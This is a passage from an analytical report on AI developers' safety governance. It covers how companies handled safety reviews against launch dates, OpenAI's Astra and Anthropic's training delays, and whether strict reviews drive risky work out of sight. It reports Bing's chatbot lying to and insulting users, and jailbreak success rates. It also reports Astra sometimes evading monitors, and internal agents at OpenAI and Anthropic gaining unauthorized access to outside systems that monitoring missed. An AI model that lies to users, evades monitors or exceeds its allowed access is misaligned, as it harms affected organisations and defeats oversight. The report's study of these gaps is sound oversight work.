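| Analysis: setting and measuring acceptable risk | 39% | 17% |

Governance has the largest gap, even though closing it needs no scientific breakthrough. Companies in other industries have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

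The frameworks were also vague about stopping. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for previously unidentified dangers. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could lead the whole industry to lower its standards over time.

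These scores measure what companies have written, and a company might behave better or worse than its documents suggest. A commitment could earn credit even if it wasn't very good, and the scoring involved subjective judgment. The criteria are demanding for such a young industry. They also come from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of the assessors, so a different group might have chosen different criteria or weights.

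The results are also a year old. Anthropic earned the top score while its policy still included the promise to pause, and OpenAI's framework does not mention the committee's power to halt a model that meets every threshold. The ranking may therefore look different now, though most of the twelve companies are probably still vague about who can stop a release.

Governments have begun to give these documents legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. Even the maximum fine is small for these companies. A new model that brought in $10 million a day would earn it back in under two and a half hours.

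Such a law can also discourage companies from making firm promises, since a company can't violate a rule it never wrote. OpenAI has named the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the California law, while its Preparedness Framework still contains internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. Breaking those stricter rules may therefore not violate the law.

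## What happened when safety concerns met a launch date?

Between 2022 and 2026, several AI companies had to choose between addressing a safety concern and launching a product on time. In the early cases, they mostly went ahead with the launch. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed work on a new model.

### A test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), the two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or before either company built it into a product. Both companies stood to gain from a launch, and none of the reviewers was an outsider who could represent the public.

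In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the joint board had approved it. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and wanted to use its models to compete with Google in search. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, didn't tell OpenAI's directors about the test. That winter he also told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

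The missing approval became widely known in June 2024, when a former OpenAI employee described it to the New York Times. Microsoft first denied the account and then reversed itself, as Senator Warren and Representative Trahan noted in a letter to Altman.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about the test in court in 2026. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model didn't pose a huge risk, but she objected to the precedent because she wanted OpenAI to have reviews that people reliably followed before the technology became more powerful. Her view seems fair, since skipping one review of a fairly weak model probably did little damage but showed that a partner with a product to launch could skip a review.

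### Bing and Bard

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users in February 2023. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly because an unreleased version of GPT-4 might give inaccurate and strange answers. Within days the chatbot was insulting people and lying to them. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its real name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he wasn't happily married. Microsoft quickly restricted the chatbot's replies.

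Fortune (2023) found that some users in India appear to have met the same bad behavior months earlier. Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of consumer marketing, made the main argument in the company's favor that month: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes the remark as an example of companies using the public as testers. Mehdi had a point, since ordinary users do find faults that staff miss. But if the Indian users did see the hostile behavior, either Microsoft already had this kind of evidence from users and launched anyway, or nobody passed the complaints to the people planning the launch.

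Google also hurried to release its chatbot, Bard, because its managers feared losing search users to Bing and to ChatGPT, which had come out in November 2022. In April 2023, Bloomberg reported that employees who tried Bard before its launch had found it dangerous or useless. One called it a "pathological liar", and another asked the company not to launch it. Members of Google's responsible AI group wrote a risk assessment saying that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. Bloomberg's sources said that the group's head, Jen Gennai, overruled them.

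Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent it to senior leaders from research, product and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with disclaimers and stronger safeguards. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023. In Cooper's terms, the reviewers recommended a hold and the gatekeepers gave a conditional go. Employees complained mostly about wrong or careless answers, so Google could correct many of the faults later, and the label "experiment" at least warned users.

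### What Altman told Murati

In November 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 for software developers. Mira Murati was the company's chief technology officer at the time. In sworn testimony that a jury heard in May 2026, she said Sam Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model didn't need to go before the Deployment Safety Board. Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati said no.

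Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel. She found that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). Reports disagree on whether the model then went before the board. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, had brought the lawsuit. His lawyer told the court that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review.

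People at the company could have honestly disagreed about whether this model needed a board review. The board had already reviewed GPT-4, and managers might see a cheaper version as an extension of the same product that crossed no new threshold. Whoever interpreted the rules would have to settle that question, and Murati's complaint was that Altman had misreported their answer.

Musk's side also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofits. According to Piedmont Exedra, he thought a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming that Musk's lawyer had the facts right, and he charged $1,500 an hour. His reasoning still seems correct, because a chief executive who can decide alone that a model needs no review also controls which models the reviewers see.

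Altman denied being dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He also said he had not tried to deceive the directors and felt bad about the misunderstandings. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people worked on safety there. But Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so his experience doesn't cover the events Murati described. Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own AI company.

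On May 18, 2026, the jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI. It found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Because the verdict rested on timing, it doesn't establish whether Altman misled Murati. Musk said he would appeal.

Her account deserves considerable weight, because she gave it under oath and had compared the two men's versions at the time. She now runs a rival company, but in 2023 she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors to justify removing him, so she seems unlikely to have invented a reason for his dismissal.

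### The board fires Altman

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, less than two weeks after the company announced GPT-4 Turbo. The directors' own testimony gives more specific reasons than the clash between safety and profit that people often describe. Toner said there was no single cause and described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's leading scientist, had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other.

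Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT a year earlier without any communication with the board (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Natasha McCauley, a director who voted to fire Altman, said that she and her colleagues doubted whether they could trust what he told them. Directors rarely see a product themselves, so a board that can't trust the chief executive has lost its main source of information about upcoming releases.

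More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. He was back after five days, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on a talk by Murati. Murati said there that the company would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring him back. Sutskever also signed the letter, later explaining that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

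The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make 700 people work for someone else, and without its staff OpenAI would have had little left to govern. Many employees also had a lot of money at stake. Josh Achiam, who had been there since at least 2018, testified in 2026 that his share of the company was worth more than $50 million. Some employees surely signed the letter out of loyalty, or because the directors had explained themselves badly, and it's impossible to tell from the letter how much each motive mattered.

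In a later article, Toner and McCauley concluded that self-governance of the kind OpenAI had tried "will not suffice". Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* summarizes their case for regulation. The episode supports one part of that case, that a board's formal powers are weak when employees and a large investor can move the business elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if directors only held back one model. Employees who would leave over the loss of a chief executive might well accept a month's delay, which OpenAI's safety committee now has the power to order.

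Campbell, who worked at OpenAI, worried that the new directors had less experience with safety than those they replaced. In 2024 the company dissolved her team, which studied the risks of future systems, and she left because she saw nowhere else in the company to do that work.

### A harmful rule that passed review

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, giving good metrics more weight than testers' unease. At Meta, according to an article published four months later, the approved rules themselves allowed harmful behavior.

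In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. They also allowed a chatbot to give false medical information and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it.

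Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the passages about children were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Meta's commercial interest was in keeping users engaged. Reuters reported, citing two people, that Mark Zuckerberg had scolded managers for being too cautious with digital companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on that account.

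Nobody needed to overrule the reviewers in this case, because a chatbot that flirted with a 13-year-old would have met the company's standards. Several departments approved those standards, perhaps because they read the long list of examples quickly or considered legal risk more than harm. The company changed the text only after a journalist asked about it.

### OpenAI holds back Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. The company said it would increase testing, stop internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and slow Astra's development until suitable safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* notes that the framework required this, and suggests that no leading developer had previously committed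 to slowing one of its models over hacking risks.

The concern came from OpenAI's own tests. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as someone opened a file in the browser.

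OpenAI had already paused some of its most advanced training, including some for Astra, for two weeks because of the July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and on August 28 it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. On September 1 it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were now sufficient. It released the model on September 3, 27 days after the first warning.

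Outsiders can't work out the length of the delay from those 27 days, because OpenAI had not announced a release date. Without the delay, Astra might have come out in the second week of August or at the end of the month. The company says only that it delayed parts of the development and release over several weeks.

The time did produce results. Researchers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, and Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. That is a large improvement, though a determined attacker can keep trying. If each of ten different tricks had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be

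1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI adds other safeguards, such as automated checks on conversations and stricter limits for suspicious accounts. It initially restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The company also accepted the risk that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors.

It is debatable how strictly OpenAI followed its rule on halting the development of Critical models. OpenAI slowed down when it suspected that Astra was at that level, which was more cautious than waiting for proof. But it confirmed the level only two days before release, when the safeguards were ready, and some work had continued in the meantime.

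OpenAI also had selfish reasons to be careful. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in would have been damaging. Several senior people working on safety and ethics had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. He thinks the company made a legitimate effort, but that market pressure will affect how long such efforts last. Toner, the former director, called the pause a positive sign.

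OpenAI later went further and chose not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Of these cases, this came closest to cancelling a product, but OpenAI dropped only one version. Customers could still use the original Astra and, by November, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What Anthropic delayed

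Anthropic's clearest act of restraint before the fall of 2026 involved Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking skills. In June the company released what Axios calls a safer version, and Dianne Penn, a head of product management, said Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative". Axios also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes release models to selected partners first. It doesn't make clear how far Anthropic had restricted the earlier Mythos, so this case is weak evidence.

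In August, while OpenAI was pausing work, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that it did not need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards described there. Three months later, it did delay training. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed the delay on November 30 in an essay about slowing AI development, and news outlets described it in different ways. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) refers to a release in its headline, although the article says the company pushed back training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) correctly describes the delay in its headline but lists "pausing model launches" among Anthropic's voluntary measures.

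Amodei writes that Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic therefore did not hold back a finished product, and Rojas (2026) confirms in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that its current models stayed on sale. The next model will probably come out later as a result, but Anthropic has not announced a release date.

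Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to bring its behavior closer to what people intend. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, mostly from the teams that make its models more capable. These transfers may be a bigger sacrifice than the six-week delay, since Amodei says the first group will stay in safety and security work indefinitely.

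Delaying at this stage was easier than delaying a release, because Anthropic had not yet spent the training money that makes a finished model hard to hold back. But nobody could examine the model yet, so the company was acting on a general judgment about its readiness rather than on a fault it had found.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It looks smaller compared with Anthropic's rate of progress. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If all progress stopped for six weeks and then continued at that rate, the remaining 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the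 old rate. Progress won't stop completely, because staff can keep improving existing models during the delay.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its lead "at many points" for its mission. He also argues that visible restraint attracts employees and customers, which leads rivals to copy it. If he is right, companies recover part of what they lose from some delays.

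### Why one share price proves little

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on November 30 and closed up 15.9% at $106.45, adding about $190 billion to its market value in a day. The rise may be some evidence that investors reward safety, but several other things happened at the same time.

정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, mentions the view that the delay increased trust in Anthropic and also gives other possible reasons for the rise in its shares. The shares had recently fallen below their original price of $83, which attracted bargain hunters. Reuters had reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in an encryption technology, and shares in security companies jumped. Other technology shares also rose. Alphabet, Google's parent, had not delayed anything and gained 7.4%, about as much as Anthropic did at the opening.

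The rise had also begun before Amodei published the essay. Anthropic gained 10.98% on the previous trading day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). More than half of Monday's gain came after the opening, when investors could already have read about the delay.

Economists usually try to separate such effects by subtracting what the market would lead them to expect:

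unexplained return = actual return − β × market return

Here β is how strongly a share normally moves with the market. The Nasdaq index rose 1.45% that day. If Anthropic's β were 1, about 14.4 percentage points of the share's rise would be unexplained, and if it were 3, about 11.5. So the market alone doesn't account for the jump. But Anthropic had been listed for only seven trading days, too few to estimate β or to know how much the stock moves on an ordinary day. The formula also can't separate the effects of the delay, the encryption report and the bargain hunters.

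Even a clean result would show only what investors expected to earn. They might have welcomed the delay because it postponed computing bills in a month when many of them worried about spending on AI. The share price would also leave out any harm to outsiders that the company would never have to pay for. Still, a listed company announced a delay and its shares did not fall, so managers at other companies have slightly less reason to assume that theirs would.

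### How the cases compare

The table covers the six cases with a reasonably clear decision about a product, a rule or a training run.

| Case | Who raised the concern | Written threshold | Cost of delay to the company | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, 2022 | OpenAI staff, afterward | Yes, for when a model needed review | Time in the contest with Google | Microsoft ran the test without approval |
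| Bard, 2023 | Employees and risk reviewers | None reported | Users lost to ChatGPT and Bing | Google launched it as an experiment |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Murati | Yes, but executives differed on whether it applied | Unknown | OpenAI released it, with or without review |
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Reuters | The rules allowed the conduct | Less engaging chatbots | Meta removed passages after questions |
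| Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's own tests | Yes, the Critical level | At most 27 days of sales after the warning | OpenAI added safeguards and released it |
| Anthropic's next model, 2026 | Management | None that the company said it had crossed | At least six weeks | Anthropic moved training to January |

In the cases where work went ahead, the people with doubts mostly lacked the authority to stop it. Murati was a senior executive, but the chief executive outranked her. In the two cases of restraint, top management either raised the concern or accepted it. The outcomes may have depended more on who held power than on how good the warnings were. Google's reviewers had a written assessment of a chatbot they could use, while Anthropic's managers were considering a model that didn't exist yet.

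A written threshold seems to help when it comes with a required action. OpenAI's framework specified what the company had to do if a model might be Critical, and the company could not have ignored that without contradicting a public document. The Deployment Safety Board also had thresholds, but they triggered a review that executives or a partner could apparently avoid. Anthropic delayed without having crossed any published threshold, so a threshold isn't necessary for a delay, but managers who act without one can change their minds just as freely.

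Delaying a launch probably also lost companies less business in 2026 than in 2023. Microsoft and Google had no established chatbot in early 2023, and each week of waiting left the market to competitors. In 2026, OpenAI could sell GPT-5.6 while it worked on Astra, and Anthropic had a full range of models on sale. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update fits this explanation, because the company had an older version to restore. If the explanation is right, restraint should be hardest for a newcomer with nothing to sell, or for a company whose only product is the dangerous one.

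Public alarm is a competing explanation. In 2023, managers had seen little worse than chatbots giving rude replies. By August 2026, agents had broken into real companies' systems, and governments were working on ways to check models before release. There are so few cases, and both conditions changed over the same period, so nobody can say which mattered more.

### The refusals nobody hears about

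These cases are a poor sample of all the times a safety concern conflicted with a launch date. Overrides become public when something goes wrong, an employee talks or a lawsuit forces people to testify. When a manager quietly tells a team to spend another month on a fault, no one is harmed and the press has nothing to report. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the new technology was. Few people outside the company would have known about the delay.

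The bias follows a simple rule:

odds of an override in the public record = true odds × (share of overrides that become public / share of delays that become public)

Suppose safety concerns conflict with launch dates in 100 cases, and companies override the concern in 30 and delay the launch in 70. If outsiders learn of 40% of the overrides and 10% of the delays, they see 12 overrides and 7 delays. Overrides then make up 63% of the known cases but only 30% of all cases.

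The public record can also overstate restraint, because companies choose which delays to announce. OpenAI publicized its caution while it was preparing to sell shares, and Anthropic did so eleven days after its own listing, when safety researchers were criticizing it. Suppose the same 100 conflicts led to 70 delays and 30 overrides. If companies announced half of the delays and outsiders learned of only 10% of the overrides, the public record would show 35 delays and 3 overrides, and companies would appear to have shown almost constant restraint.

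Employees are the most likely source of information about hidden overrides, but they have reasons to keep quiet. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's recent firings show the danger of leaving companies to supervise themselves. Koch is an advocate, and employers sometimes dismiss people for good reasons. But someone who has watched colleagues lose their jobs will probably be more hesitant to tell a reporter about a skipped review. The test in India took place in public, and the press mentioned it within months, but the missing approval took about a year and a half to become widely known.

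## Does a strict review push risky work to places with less oversight?

When managers stop a project, the people working on it may carry on without telling them, which is known as bootlegging. A strict review could cause more bootlegging simply by rejecting more projects. Other risky work is never reviewed at all. An AI company's programmers may use a new model for weeks before anyone meets to discuss its release, and a stricter release review wouldn't change that.

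The difference matters when deciding how strict a review should be, because a more lenient review might bring a rejected project back under oversight but would not affect a model that no review covers.

### Counting the projects that continue

In the earlier set of 100 hypothetical projects, managers approve 2 of the 20 dangerous ones and stop the other 18. If a third of the 18 stopped teams continue in secret, 6 dangerous projects run without the company's knowledge, and its records include only the 2 that managers approved.

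The review has still helped, because 8 dangerous projects are running instead of 20. But a hidden project may do more harm than an open one, since nobody monitors it and few people know whom to call if something goes wrong. Let D be the number of dangerous projects, A the number that managers approve, m the share of stopped projects that continue, and k the harm from a hidden project relative to an open one. The total harm, counted in open projects, is

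A + k × m × (D − A)

Without a review, the total would be D, so the review reduces harm as long as k × m is less than 1. If a third of the stopped projects continue, the company would be better off without a review only if hidden projects were more than three times as harmful as open ones. If one in ten continues, hidden projects would have to be more than ten times as harmful.

A stricter review can backfire if fewer people obey it. Suppose managers tighten the review until no dangerous project passes, but half of the stopped teams are frustrated enough to continue anyway. Ten dangerous projects are then running, two more than under the looser review.

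The review also stops 40 sound projects. If a third of those continue in hiding, the hidden work would include about 13 sound projects and 6 dangerous ones. Nearly a third of the hidden projects would then be dangerous, compared with 4.8% of the approved ones.

Much therefore depends on m, and on whether stricter review raises it. Studies of bootlegging give some idea, but they mostly measure secret work in general, not the share of rejected projects that continue.

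### How much secret work there is

Bootlegging seems to be common. *The impact of authentic leadership on employees’ bootleg innovation behavior* (2025) cites research in which over 80% of enterprises reported it, though one secret project would be enough for a large company to count.

The most detailed figures come from one large technology company, which Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal (2014) give the pseudonym Neptune in *Going Underground*. Neptune sets aside no time for researchers to pursue their own ideas, and managers audit their hours. Criscuolo and colleagues interviewed 35 people and then sent an anonymous survey to all 600 senior scientists and engineers on the company's technical career track. They received 408 replies, of which 238 were complete enough for the main analysis.

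On average, these people recalled spending about 14% of their working week on unofficial projects in 2007. The true figure could be higher. Some interviewees had been afraid to describe such work in a survey that management supported, so the survey used mild phrases such as "unofficial projects".

Much of this was early work on ideas that managers hadn't seen yet. A product developer said it was a mistake to ask management about anything new, because managers always refuse. Others continued after a refusal. One engineer and a colleague proposed a product, and their managers told them consumers would hate it. The two made some by hand and gave it to ten people who lived nearby, nine of whom loved it. That was useful evidence that the product could sell, but it also meant that members of the public tried a product the company had declined to develop. The survey had no separate question about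 work that managers had rejected, so it can't show how common such cases were.

A company that punishes secret projects only when they fail in effect encourages employees to start them. Neptune's employees also had a career reason to take the risk. Each year the company gave about a quarter of them its top rating for innovation, which depended on results and affected pay and promotion. Criscuolo and colleagues estimate that raising someone's unofficial work from 14% to 23% of the week increased their probability of a top rating by 17%. The benefit appeared only in units that were already innovative or where many colleagues also did unofficial work.

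### Whether stricter reviews cause more of it

Neptune had always required researchers to register early ideas, but during the study it happened to start evaluating and selecting them more strictly. If strict reviews lead researchers to work in secret, unofficial work should have increased.

People's unofficial hours fell by about a sixth on average between 2007 and 2010 (a mean change in log hours of −0.19). But responses varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.09 in the log change. If the log changes followed a bell curve, roughly one person in five more than doubled their unofficial hours. Those who increased them were less likely to earn the top rating, perhaps because their work had become too different from what the company wanted or because colleagues had stopped helping.

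The study by Criscuolo and colleagues is the closest thing to a direct test, but it has serious gaps. It had no comparison group of researchers whose reviews stayed the same, and people had to remember how they had spent their time three years earlier. A global recession also began during those three years and may have left everyone with fewer spare hours.

Surveys of more companies also find that strictness has mixed effects. In *Do formal management practices impact the emergence of bootlegging behavior?*, Globocnik and Salomo (2014) found that formal procedures at the start of development encouraged bootlegging by making employees more confident in their ability to innovate, but also made them less likely to ignore official channels and gather their own resources. Autonomy and rewards for innovation increased bootlegging.

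*Organizational Antecedents to Bootlegging* (Globocnik, Peña Häufler and Salomo, 2022), a later survey of 930 people in 124 firms, similarly found more bootlegging where managers encouraged employees to develop their own ideas, and less where senior managers were closely involved in innovation. These are associations, and a firm with many inventive people might have both more encouragement and more secret projects. But they suggest that a company's enthusiasm for new ideas produces at least as much hidden work as strict reviews do.

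Mainemelis (2010), in *Stealing Fire*, offers a theory that would explain this. When a company asks for new ideas, it usually gets more than it can fund. Managers reject some, and the people who proposed them still want to pursue them but have no permitted way to. If someone then violates an order to stop, Mainemelis calls it creative deviance. In this theory, a company can increase disobedience by funding fewer ideas or by asking for more. Enforcement also matters, and a company that values creativity above obedience tends to enforce its orders inconsistently.

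Mainemelis gives five examples of people who defied orders. A designer at Pontiac ignored three orders to stop building a prototype of the Fiero sports car. An engineer at 3M kept working on a machine for cutting tape after his manager told him to stop or lose his job. A scientist at the Japanese company Nichia invented bright LED lighting against the chief executive's repeated orders. The other two are an engineer at Hewlett-Packard and the director of *The Godfather*. *Don't cramp my style!* (Criscuolo and ter Wal, 2017) adds the inventor of the Post-it note, who worked on his weak glue in secret for six years after the company abandoned it.

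All six cases are success stories, so they are weak evidence of what usually happens. Secret projects that waste years of work are rarely written up, and companies have good reason not to publicize ones that hurt somebody. Mainemelis treats disobedience as neither good nor bad in itself, because nobody can know in advance whether a new idea will work. He also cites a laboratory study by Staw and Boettger in which people tended to follow even obviously flawed instructions. If employees behave the same way, most projects that managers order stopped do stop.

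The best support for the worry about strict reviews comes from interviews at two professional service firms. *In direct breach of managerial edicts* concludes that this kind of disobedience arises only where a company has formalized its research and development and organizes its work in certain ways. It points to a preoccupation with efficiency and metrics, disregard for practical know-how, and inconsistent responses from managers when people break the rules. Two firms can't establish that formal reviews are always necessary for disobedience, and de Jong, Mulhuijzen and Schemmann (2025), in *The nature of underground innovation*, note that some secret projects don't fit the scarce-resources explanation. Still, the interviews suggest how a review could cause trouble that wouldn't show up in a count of its rejections. People may resent criteria that leave out what they know, and then see colleagues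 break the rules without consequences.

Strict gates can also harm projects that remain under review. Sethi and Iqbal (2008), in *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products*, surveyed 120 projects that used the stage-gate process. Where managers repeatedly applied strict, objective criteria, teams became less able to change course and failed to learn during the project, especially when the technology was changing quickly. Novel products then did worse in the market. Conditional approvals, which are supposed to make gates more flexible, did not help.

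Sethi and Iqbal measured sales rather than safety or secret work. But a team that can't depart from its approved plan will struggle to respond to an unexpected fault, and AI changes as quickly and unpredictably as almost any technology. Their findings also give the developer of a novel product a sensible reason to put off review for as long as possible.

### Why hidden work is different in AI

A secret project at a company like Neptune usually has to return for review eventually, because one engineer can't manufacture and sell a product alone. Bootlegging therefore delays review more often than it avoids it. The later review limits the danger, but it also gives a rejected project another chance.

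Suppose each review approves a dangerous project 10% of the time and a sound one 50% of the time. If every rejected team tries up to three times and each decision is independent, the chances of eventual approval are

dangerous: 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

sound: 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

The relative pass rate rises from 0.2 to 0.31. Real decisions aren't independent, since managers remember the last meeting and the team comes back with new evidence. That could help if the team spent the time between meetings fixing the fault. But if it collected evidence that customers love the product, as the two engineers did, a commercial review would probably weigh that evidence heavily.

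Many physical products are dangerous mainly when large numbers of people use them, so a prototype hidden in a laboratory does little harm. But an AI agent can do harm as soon as somebody gives it access to a real computer, so a hidden project can cause an accident long before it returns for review.

Some AI projects are hard to hide because they cost so much. A team whose managers refuse to fund a large training run can't secretly use hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power. But an employee who already has access to a strong model can connect it to a new tool or remove an inconvenient approval step in an afternoon. Someone who spends five or six unofficial hours a week on a project can also get more done with an agent, because it keeps working after they go home.

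### Internal work that monitoring missed

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 audit at OpenAI, which found that AI agents in the company's internal training and tests had gained unauthorized access to systems at Hugging Face and at OpenAI itself. Engineers had first noticed some of the unauthorized traffic about two months earlier.

Risky work can end up with less oversight even if nobody defies a review. In its August account, OpenAI said its monitoring had concentrated on employees' use of its strongest models and on major reinforcement learning runs. It had not covered every training run or other use in which a model had access to tools. A model with tools can run programs or look things up online, so it can affect things outside the conversation.

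OpenAI responded by suspending research tasks in which its strongest models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the tasks one by one to decide which could safely resume, in effect creating a review for work that had not had one. On August 18, a significant number of tasks involving Astra, the model that OpenAI delayed that month, were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research given priority.

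OpenAI also widened its monitoring, which is now required whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For Astra, the requirement also covers all other tool use. The company also separated risky tasks from the internet and from one another, so that a single breach should not give an agent access to everything else.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any part of its development over safety. It had held release reviews for years. These agents went unseen because of a gap in what OpenAI chose to monitor, not because a strict release review pushed them out of sight. A review could have done that only if OpenAI had considered releasing the agents and refused. Training and testing come before that decision, so the same work would have gone on under even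 the most permissive release review.

Other companies had similar gaps. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own evaluations and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Incidents this rare, about one in 35,000 records, are easy to miss without a deliberate search. The affected organizations had never agreed to take part in a test.

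Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release decision is the last of perhaps hundreds. Someone has already chosen which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to classify as minor. A company can have a demanding release review and still make most of these choices without much scrutiny.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

Companies may soon have a more direct reason to keep dangerous models in-house. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Part of the debate is whether to stop releasing the strongest models and use them only internally. Some employees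 would go further and stop training new ones.

A review would clearly move risk if a company judged a model too dangerous for customers but then used it internally, where outsiders would see much less of it. The company's release statistics would improve even though the model was still in use.

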